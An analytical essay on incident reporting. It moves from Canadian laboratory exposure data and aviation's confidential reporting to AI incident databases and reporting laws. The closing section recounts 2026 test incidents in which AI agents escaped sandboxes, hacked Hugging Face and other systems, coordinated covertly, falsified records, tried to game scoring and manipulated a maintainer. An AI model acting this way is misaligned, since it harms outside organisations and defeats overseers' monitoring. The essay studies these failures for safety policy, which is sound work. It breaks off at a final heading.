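The agency's March 2018 change to its exposure form is a weak explanation for the rise. The new questions gave examples of human factors, and people would normally reach them only after deciding to file a report. The change better explains why human factors grew from 13 to 22 per cent of the causes cited. If it had also made people much more willing to report, the count should have stayed high, but it fell to 61 the next year.

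Balbontin and colleagues suggest that laboratories were becoming more aware of their duty to report, and two details support this. Mentions of sharp objects rose from 13 to 28, and mentions of animals and of equipment each rose from one to eight. Greater awareness could increase reports of such different accidents at once, but it is hard to think of a change in laboratory work that would. Facilities also rated 57 per cent of the 2018 incidents as minor, compared with 48 per cent over the seven years, as one would expect if they had begun to report events they used to ignore.

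But greater awareness should also have produced more reports of missing pathogens and other incidents without an exposure, and those rose only from 63 to 70. It also does not explain the fall in 2019. Better reporting probably accounts for part of the jump, but the published figures do not show how much. The facilities' internal records might show this. If they contained about as many exposures in 2018 as in 2017, the increase came from facilities reporting a larger share of the exposures they recorded.

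### Less work in 2020, or fewer reports?

Exposure incidents fell from 61 in 2019 to 39 in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed some laboratories and reduced staff in others. Licences stay active while laboratories are closed, so the rate per licence also fell, which could make laboratories look safer. If laboratories did 36 per cent less of the relevant work than in 2019, the risk per hour of work did not change.

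Other laboratories were busy with COVID-19 tests, but this may also have lowered the count. These tests usually start with a swab from a patient, and laboratories do not have to report exposures to unprocessed samples. Staff who moved from growing bacteria to testing swabs could have had fewer reportable incidents even if they worked longer hours.

The severity ratings are evidence against another possibility, that overstretched staff stopped reporting trivial incidents. Facilities rated 54 per cent of reported incidents in 2020 as negligible, the lowest grade, which was a higher share than in any other year from 2016 to 2022. That share should have fallen if staff had stopped reporting trivial incidents.

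Less laboratory work is therefore the most likely explanation for the low rate in 2020. It is less convincing for 2022, when the rate was even lower, unless laboratories were still doing much less work than usual. Balbontin and colleagues concluded that the rate had decreased over time and reached its lowest point in 2022. In 2024 the rate was higher than in any earlier year except 2018, so the low rates of 2020 to 2022 are poor evidence of a lasting improvement in safety.

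### Is private industry safer?

From 2016 to 2023, private companies averaged 11.5 exposure incidents a year per 1,000 licences, while government public health laboratories averaged 165.3. Private facilities held about half of all licences in 2023 but reported only four of the 63 incidents.

A licence is a poor measure of activity because it can cover a few people or a large institution, and the agency does not collect data on the size of each facility's workforce. If a typical public health licence covers 14 times as much hands-on work as a private one, the two sectors are equally safe per hour of that work. In 1963, Phillips and Jemski also used size to explain why government laboratories reported more infections than commercial ones.

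The work differs too. Tran and colleagues found that many exposures happened when staff examined cultures on an open bench without knowing that the cultures contained a dangerous pathogen. This is a normal hazard in a laboratory that identifies bacteria from patients, whereas a company that works with one known strain can choose its precautions in advance.

Private companies may also report less. In 2024 their incidents affected an average of four people each, the most of any sector and about twice the overall average. One possible explanation is that companies report accidents that many people witnessed but not a needlestick that only one person knew about. With so few incidents, though, a single large one could also produce that average.

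At the rate that academic laboratories reported in 2023, private facilities would have had about 79 incidents, so under-reporting could explain the whole gap only if they reported just one in 20. The Belgian survey suggests that under-reporting on this scale is possible, but differences in size and work probably explain much of the gap. Inspectors could help measure under-reporting by publishing the share of internally recorded incidents that facilities in each sector reported.

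### Who decides that an incident was minor

Facilities rated 84 per cent of the incidents from 2016 to 2022 as negligible or minor, two incidents as major and none as catastrophic. Balbontin and colleagues infer that safety measures "seem highly effective" in preventing major and catastrophic incidents. They acknowledge that the ratings are the reporters' own judgements, and that the reporter may not have been present at the incident.

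Facilities' severity ratings can be generous. The agency's definition of "major" includes a high risk of disease, but facilities gave that rating to only two incidents, both involving suspected infections, and to none of the ten with a confirmed infection. A mild stomach illness may not deserve the word "major", but the scale evidently does not measure how often safeguards fail to prevent infection.

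Even accurate ratings would not support the inference, because the share of reported incidents that are minor depends on what people report. Suppose a laboratory has ten serious and 90 minor incidents a year and reports all the serious ones. If it reports ten of the minor ones, half of its reported incidents are minor. If it reports all 90, the share is 90 per cent, although its safeguards are the same.

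The medical outcomes are better evidence. Of the 781 people, 753 did not develop an infection, and the agency received no report of chronic illness. This suggests that noticed exposures seldom do lasting harm. But 92 per cent of those exposed had a medical consultation or treatment, and most of the pathogens were in group 2. The outcomes therefore reflect the care people received and the pathogens involved, as well as the safeguards meant to prevent exposure, which had already failed in most of these cases.

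### How aviation gets pilots to report their own mistakes

If a technician tells nobody about a needlestick, inspectors cannot find it, so the regulator depends on the technician's willingness to report it. American aviation has tried to encourage reporting since the 1970s. GAO's *Biological Laboratories* (2010) describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System began and how it works.

Investigators of a fatal airline crash near Berryville, Virginia, found that sharing information about earlier crews' near misses in the area might have prevented it. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a voluntary reporting programme, but few people were willing to report to the body that could punish them. Within months, the agency handed the programme to NASA.

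A pilot who misunderstands a controller and climbs to the wrong altitude can describe the mistake in a report to NASA, which has no power to penalise pilots. NASA's analysts select reports of the most hazardous events for closer study and can contact the pilot for details. They remove the names of the pilot, the airline and the airport, and destroy the part of the original that identifies the pilot so that nobody can obtain it through a court. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and the airlines, publishes a monthly bulletin and lets outside researchers use its database of reports.

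The FAA may still learn of the mistake from another source, such as the controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if they reported the mistake to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or evidence of incompetence, and a pilot who has committed another violation in the previous five years cannot use it. Serious accidents go to a separate investigating body.

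By 2010 the system was receiving about 50,000 reports a year. Research that GAO reviewed suggests pilots would not report without the protection from penalties. The early failure under the FAA supports having an independent body receive the reports, although publicity also helped the later system grow. Protection may affect which mistakes pilots report, since a pilot gains most by reporting one that somebody else saw. Some FAA staff distrusted the reports for this reason. A self-interested report can still describe a real hazard, but the number of reports is a poor estimate of how often pilots make mistakes.

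Such systems depend on trust, which is easily lost. GAO reports that New Zealand's first aviation reporting system failed after a breach of confidentiality. In the United States, four major airlines withdrew from another voluntary programme after courts forced disclosures, though they later rejoined.

Reporting systems do not always need an outside recipient. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, let staff report either to their own hospital or to NASA. The hospitals received about 1,000 reports for each one that went to NASA. Staff had evidently come to trust the internal system, partly because they helped analyse reports and saw that reports led to repairs rather than punishment. Staff who feared their managers could still report to NASA until the department ended that option in 2009 to save money.

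### What GAO and Chatham House proposed for laboratories

A case in GAO's review shows why laboratories need to share information about their accidents. In 2000, two American microbiologists died of infections with *Neisseria meningitidis*, which can cause meningitis. Investigators then found 14 earlier, unreported laboratory infections with the same bacterium, eight of them fatal. GAO thought the two deaths might have been prevented if others had known of the danger. In Canada in 2024, more exposure incidents involved this bacterium than any other pathogen.

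GAO advised Congress that a national reporting system for all biological laboratories should be voluntary and open to every worker, including cleaners and security staff. Workers should be able to describe events in their own words, online or by post, and choose whether to report to their own laboratory or an outside body. GAO preferred confidential reports to anonymous ones because analysts often need to ask the person reporting for more information. It warned that removing names might not conceal identities in a small field, where colleagues can guess who was involved from the pathogen and the experiment.

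GAO also recommended that the compulsory select agent system let laboratories report hazards before anyone was exposed, and give those that reported limited protection from penalties. The health department rejected both ideas, saying the system already collected enough information and the law did not let it offer immunity. GAO answered that the law set only maximum fines, so officials could fine a laboratory less if it had reported properly.

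Ross and Harper's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023), written for the British think tank Chatham House, proposed that every country systematically collect reports of accidents and near misses and analyse their root causes. They noted that many laboratories record accidents in a ledger but never tell national authorities, and that some have a reporting policy but no money to carry it out. They wanted governments to consider incentives for reporting, a possible global norm and ways to verify compliance. But they doubted that more regulation would always help, since an unenforced rule may not fix the underlying problem.

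GAO and Chatham House differ mainly in emphasis. GAO concentrated on persuading individual workers to report, while Ross and Harper gave more attention to national governments, which would have to build and pay for reporting systems. Canada already has much of what Ross and Harper wanted, including compulsory reporting, identification of root causes, and inspections. Its experience suggests that these measures produce useful data but do not show how many incidents go unreported.

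### Protecting reporters without excusing negligence

Immunity may let careless people escape punishment, but the threat of a fine can also lead people to conceal an accident. Suppose, as in the Texas A&M example, that concealment carries a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million loss, or $100,000 on average. If reporting would cost $250,000, including a $200,000 fine, concealment is cheaper. If the regulator waived the fine for prompt reports, reporting would cost only $50,000 and become cheaper than concealment. Without a waiver, the regulator would have to raise the chance of discovery above 25 per cent to make reporting cheaper.

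The waiver works only if concealing an incident still carries a serious penalty. It would also have done little to encourage reporting by an institution that feared losing grants or its reputation more than a fine, as Texas A&M may have. The aviation system reduces the risk of abuse by excluding deliberate acts, crimes and incompetence. A laboratory version could use similar limits, protecting a technician who pricked a finger but not a manager who ordered staff to skip safety training. Ross and Harper also wanted investigators to look at senior decision-makers, including those who ignore workers' concerns or make workers afraid to report. Under this approach, protecting workers who report can make it easier to hold managers to account.

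Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking a laboratory, because they do not know its name. The Sunshine Project exposed Texas A&M by obtaining documents that identified the university, which would have been impossible if the law had sealed them. Two separate reporting channels can reduce this conflict. Laboratories could be required to report infections and escapes under their own names, and to report near misses and hazards to a confidential system intended mainly for learning. Aviation divides reports in roughly this way. There would still be disputes about which channel an incident belongs in, since a laboratory would have an incentive to describe a real exposure as a near miss.

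### When a rising count is good news

Better incentives to report should raise the number of reported incidents. Suppose a group of laboratories cuts its exposures from 100 a year to 80, while the share that staff report rises from 30 to 60 per cent. The official count would rise from 30 to 48, and a reader who looked only at the count would think safety had become much worse.

The internal reporting system at the veterans' hospitals received 300 reports in 2000 and 75,000 in 2005. Care could hardly have become 250 times as dangerous in five years, so nearly all of the increase must have come from staff reporting events they had previously kept to themselves or not thought worth reporting. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body, likewise treat a fall in a power plant's reports from one year to the next as a possible warning that managers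 have stopped supporting reporting.

A rise in reports can mean that accidents are becoming more common, not just that people are reporting more openly. If a regulator interpreted more reports as greater openness and fewer as greater safety, no figures could count against the laboratories. The severity of the incidents can help distinguish the two explanations. GAO notes that the nuclear body received more reports over the years while the proportion of serious ones declined, which suggests that plants were reporting more small problems. This is weak evidence of safety, since the proportion can fall even when the number of serious events does not. A steady or falling number of serious events would be more reassuring, particularly if those events were hard to leave unreported.

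Canada's latest rise is hard to interpret for this reason. Tran and colleagues attribute it partly to a return to normal work and partly to better knowledge of how to report, after several years of webinars, courses and inspections. The typical delay before a report also fell to five days, the shortest since 2020, which fits their explanation. But the rates in hospitals and public health laboratories were significantly higher than in earlier years, and those laboratories may have had more accidents. There were too few infections to show whether accidents increased, with three confirmed and one suspected in 2023, and one confirmed and two suspected in 2024.

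## What AI incident databases and reporting laws count

Canadian laboratories report their exposures to a single agency, which publishes yearly totals, but AI has no equivalent system. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, under some definitions, nearly does. The public learns of these incidents mostly from a few collections based largely on news reports. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report a narrow range of incidents to officials.

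### How curators build the collections

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people to send in news articles, court filings and social media posts. Its editors decide whether each submission describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to record publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on whether every claim is true. Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

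A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The database therefore leaves out most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, so nobody can use it to learn how often safeguards are tested.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and mostly automatic collection. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In practice, the monitor applies these categories broadly.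 In November 2026, it listed 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident and a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years as a hazard.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public-interest project that collects both incidents involving these systems and disputes about how organisations use them. It promises confidentiality to people who submit its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, but requires their real names.

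The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's records by cause, type of harm and severity. It collects no incidents of its own, so it cannot contain one that the database missed.

### The hotel that lost its bookings

Suppose a company selling booking software uses an AI agent to clear old files overnight. The agent misreads its instructions and deletes a hotel's reservations for the summer. The hotel complains the next morning. The company's engineers first suspect a faulty script, then find the agent's commands in their logs. They restore most of the data from a backup, apologise and restrict what the agent can delete.

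The company has done well to get this far in recording the failure, because automated monitoring misses many. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38 per cent of the incidents. But the company has no reason to tell anyone else, and the hotel cares more about recovering its bookings than about making the failure public.

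If the hotel's manager complains on social media, a contributor might send the post to the AI Incident Database. An editor would probably accept it, because the database counts damage to intangible property as harm. The MIT tracker could then include it. The OECD monitor would include the event only if a news outlet covered it. If another outlet wrote about it a week later, the monitor might count it twice, because it adds articles to an event for only four days. An engineer could tip off AIAAIC in confidence, but AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so an event that stayed secret would not qualify.

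Similar events have reached the incident databases when they happened to prominent people, whose problems are much more likely to make the news. The AI Incident Database has a record of an agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. The OECD monitor lists the case of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, whose lecture notes Anthropic's Claude deleted during a routine editing task. Baude later recovered them.

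*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of filters, much like the recording chain, that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is likely to pass them all, while the harm from a credit-scoring model that slowly disadvantages certain neighbourhoods in a country with little English-language press is likely to fail several. Events inside a company can also stay out of the database because the company doesn't disclose them, even when it understands exactly what happened.

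*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also points out that voluntary public databases usually lack the records investigators need most, which are an agent's activity logs and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. A news story about the hotel could establish that the bookings disappeared, but not why. The agent might have misunderstood the request, received a wrong list of files from another program or obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in one of the files, and each cause would need a different remedy.

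### What the totals cannot support

In mid-November 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, while the highest record number on the front page of the AI Incident Database was 1828. The database holds somewhat fewer records than that, because editors merge duplicates and retire the extra numbers.

The OECD total includes hazards and many duplicates and general articles about a type of harm, so its larger size doesn't mean it captures ten times as much harm. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in mid-2026, 5,312 of its 14,530 entries were hazards. They searched it for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases were left.

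Changes over time are no easier to interpret. In the February *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 108 records that the AI Incident Database had added in three months. The August *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 for May to July, an increase of 37 per cent. But Atherton, who edits the database, warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The August count partly reflects where Atherton searched. At least 13 of the 148 titles, or about 9 per cent, mention Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because reports of fake election videos there had led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases.

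The same batch included a 2021 arrest in which police had allegedly relied on facial recognition. Because editors add some incidents late, recent years look safer now than they will when the records are more complete. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the counts for past years keep changing.

The OECD describes its monitor as a record of media discourse and says it probably captures only a subset of incidents. According to the monitor's front page, incidents have received more attention lately but make up a smaller share of all AI news. That share would fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, even if harm had increased.

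Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw incident count depends on how much people use AI (N), how often each use causes harm (λ) and how likely an incident is to be reported (p). In the notation used earlier for laboratories, the expected count is pλN. If N triples while λ halves and p doubles, the expected count triples even though each use is half as likely to cause harm.

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate growth in use from changes in harm per conversation, looking at conversations in which US users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60 to 33 per cent. Over the same period, matching records in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12, which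 on its own would suggest that chatbots had become far more dangerous. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and the researchers' model gives a probability of only 59 per cent that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

Sorting incidents by severity could help, since serious ones are harder to miss, but people often disagree about severity. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched this low standard.

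### What companies must report by law

A legal duty to report could capture incidents that never make the news. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count a 2023 Chinese regulation, but it covers illegal content rather than accidents.

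The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on reporting serious incidents, Article 73 for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run a power grid, and Article 55 for the most capable general-purpose models. Both use the same definition of a serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

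California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which broadly means that one event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage;
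- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition instead. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

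| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Same as California |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, as announced at signing |
| Recipient | National authorities | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | New state office, as announced at signing |
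| Publication | Not required | Not required | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Individual reports not required |
| Near misses | No | No | Only some deception by a model | Same as California |
| Start | August 2026 in the original Act | August 2025 | January 2026 | 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk AI systems, in many cases to December 2027. Article 73 covers little while the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed, so a lack of reports then would not be evidence of safety.

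Mengesha and colleagues write that neither state law requires public disclosure. This is true of individual reports, but California's emergency office must send the governor and legislature a yearly summary without company names. The first summary is due in 2027, so California's law requires no official total before then.

The hotel's lost bookings would not be reportable under any of these laws, because booking software is not a high-risk use in the EU, nobody was injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. More alarming events can also fall outside the definitions. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident under California's first heading. The 2026 break-ins, in which models entered real outside systems during tests, would probably not qualify either unless the models deceived the developer.

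The deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident. A developer that monitors its agents closely will therefore have more to report than one that seldom reads its logs, just as blood tests gave Texas A&M more to report.

### Choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They identified seven choices in designing a reporting system: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, what types of incident it covers, whether it includes near misses, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report.

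A reporting system's purpose affects most other choices about its design. Wei and Heim found that few systems both help companies learn and hold them to account, because penalties discourage candid reports. They suggest that separate systems may be needed, as in American aviation.

Reports should also come from several kinds of people. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach US aviation records. At least ten other sources supplement the main reporting system, and air traffic staff alone supply 7 per cent of the reports. AI incidents, like brucellosis infections, can be harder to recognise than bird strikes, so AI incident reporting may never reach that level. But different parties also held different information about the hotel's bookings: the hotel knew what was missing, the software company had the logs, and the model's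 developer might have known whether other customers had the same problem. Two independent channels would also allow a capture–recapture estimate of how many incidents both had missed.

Regulators would still have to decide what to count as one incident. If a flaw in a single model leads agents to delete data at 400 companies, the register could show one incident or 400. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. The decision matters for zero-incident claims because incidents and activity need to be counted in the same unit. A developer that counts the flaw once but divides by millions of sessions will report a misleadingly low rate.

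AI can also contribute to accidents in biological laboratories. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, predicts that AI will increase the amount and speed of biological work and draw in people with little safety training. It proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses involving both AI and biology, building on existing systems such as the US select agent programme. If an AI-planned experiment exposed a technician to a pathogen, the laboratory might not mention the AI in its report, and the exposure would probably never appear in an AI incident database.

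GovAI wants the registry to have more participants than existing systems and to cover AI-enabled work. Both would be necessary, because the select agent programme covers only listed pathogens. GovAI worries most about hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, but they would be the hardest to reach because they often work outside any system that could require or encourage a report.

### Objections to wider duties

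Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, however small. The obvious objection is the work this would create for companies and for the officials who read the reports. If a developer ran a billion agent sessions a month and one in 100,000 involved a near miss, it would file 10,000 reports a month. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about ten people working full time. A large developer could afford that many staff, but a regulator that received as many reports from every developer might overlook the few that mattered.

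But officials do not need a full account of every minor event. Developers could report a monthly total for each type of near miss and the number of sessions, then give details of all serious events and a random sample of the rest. This would take much less work, and the session counts would supply the measure of total activity that news collections lack. Ignoring minor events altogether could hide serious harm because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, harms that look insignificant one at a time can be severe in aggregate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments be able to revise reporting thresholds as the technology changes. A regulator could then narrow a reporting requirement that produced too many useless reports.

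Security is a better reason to limit publication than to limit reporting. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its restrictions could help an attacker, and logs may contain customers' private information. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names. A regulator can reduce these risks by leaving logs with the company until investigators need them and by delaying publication of technical details until the flaw is fixed. Neither risk justifies withholding the number of incidents, which would hardly help an attacker.

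Legal exposure is harder to deal with because a report that admits a mistake could become evidence in a lawsuit, and a company's lawyers may advise its engineers to write down as little as possible. Legislators could stop courts from using near-miss reports as evidence while leaving victims free to sue over actual harm. Like laboratories, companies would be tempted to describe harm as a near miss, so false or incomplete reports would need to lose this protection. Even then, a regulator would have to compare reports with internal records, as Canada's inspectors do.

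### What an empty register would mean

The EU does not require anyone to publish incident reports, so the absence of published reports is not evidence of safety. If national authorities announced that they had received no reports about high-risk systems, it would mean only that no company had recognised and reported a serious incident. There could still have been near misses, or harm from systems outside the high-risk categories. A similar announcement from the European AI Office about general-purpose models would cover only the few developers whose models fall under Article 55, and would also leave out near misses.

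If California's summary listed no incidents, that would be good evidence that no frontier model had caused a known disaster, but the public would probably know that without a register. An empty summary would be weak evidence that disasters are unlikely. If the law covers ten developers and they report everything, then by the rule of three, a year without an incident gives an upper limit of 0.3 critical safety incidents per developer per year, or three a year across all ten.

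The summary could add most to public knowledge under the deception clause, because a model that misleads its developer may do no visible harm. An empty summary is also hardest to trust on deception, because a developer that has been successfully deceived won't know there is anything to report.

New York's register will have no entries before 2027. After that, an empty New York register would add little evidence to an empty Californian one, because many of the same developers would be applying the same definition to the same events. An incident that a developer failed to notice would be missing from both.

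## AI models that entered real systems during tests, 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The earliest break-in by an Anthropic model had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Developers test a model's hacking ability before release to find out what safeguards it needs. They often switch off the filters that would stop it from hacking, to measure everything it can do. Safety during the test then depends largely on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. In a typical exercise, the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

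### How OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had found an intruder in its systems that week. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but the company did not know which model the agents ran on.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, its agents reached the internet from a sandbox on 8 July, broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and copied private code. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Investigators traced the activity to a hacking test and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI called Hugging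 Face on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

OpenAI's live monitoring led it to the Hugging Face break-in only indirectly. The alert on 19 July concerned a later, separate attack on OpenAI's own computers. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, the company might have first heard about the break-in from Hugging Face.

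OpenAI's staff had also seen earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders linked it to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and let hacking tests resume on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

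People noticed these events, which is the first step of the recording chain, but the second step failed. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered. Dugway's staff had made a similar mistake when they treated each failed sterility test as a reason to irradiate the batch again.

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the earlier signs. The technical report disclosed them five weeks later and acknowledged that some could have led to an earlier response.

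### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible.

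The investigation did not cover the agents' earlier behaviour in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI investigated the incident. The researchers did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report, so the account of the missed warnings relies on what OpenAI reported. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, though METR states that the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

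METR and OpenAI appear to disagree about how reliable the agents' records are. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had made the record show a different action from the one they took, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. This matters because anyone who searches old transcripts for incidents has to assume that they are accurate.

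### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began a look-back review, a search of old records for incidents missed at the time. By the next day it had identified three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic informed Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July.

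The three incidents happened in April or later. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and believed this itself, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one incident, Claude published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. The repository's security system removed the software after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only through its review. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, so without the review these break-ins might still be unknown.

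The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained the incident. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September. Anthropic's September assessment describes a much wider search that followed, covering about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

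Anthropic's ordinary checks had therefore caught none of the four incidents. If the checks catch each incident with probability *p*, they miss all four with probability (1 − *p*)^4, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.53. Four misses are thus compatible with any catch rate from zero to about half. The true uncertainty is greater, because all four incidents came from the same contractor's tests and are not independent.

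The first search found three incidents and the second found the same three plus one more, so the capture–recapture formula estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that none were missed. This estimate may be too low, because the people who ran the second search already knew about all four incidents and could make sure that it found them. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents with wide access to the company's transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. If METR searches them without relying on Anthropic's list of incidents, the overlap between its findings and that list will be more informative.

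Claude could also be misled by the transcripts it reviews. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it missed the incident with the malicious software. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The wide search did find that incident, but a less conspicuous one might be harder to catch.

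Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the fault lay mostly in how the tests were set up rather than in the model's behaviour. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. A register that counted only misbehaviour by models would have left these incidents out in July and included them in September.

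### A British test with the internet left on

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, had a similar case, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

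On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's transcripts within minutes, stopped every run within an hour, and published an account on 4 August. This was the quickest of the discoveries, but AISI acknowledges that the monitoring was not designed to watch the test and caught the behaviour only after it had happened. An agent that had sent its data out in a more ordinary way might have carried on longer.

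AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The smallpox laboratory in Birmingham had similarly relied on its long history while its work was growing.

### Meta and Google

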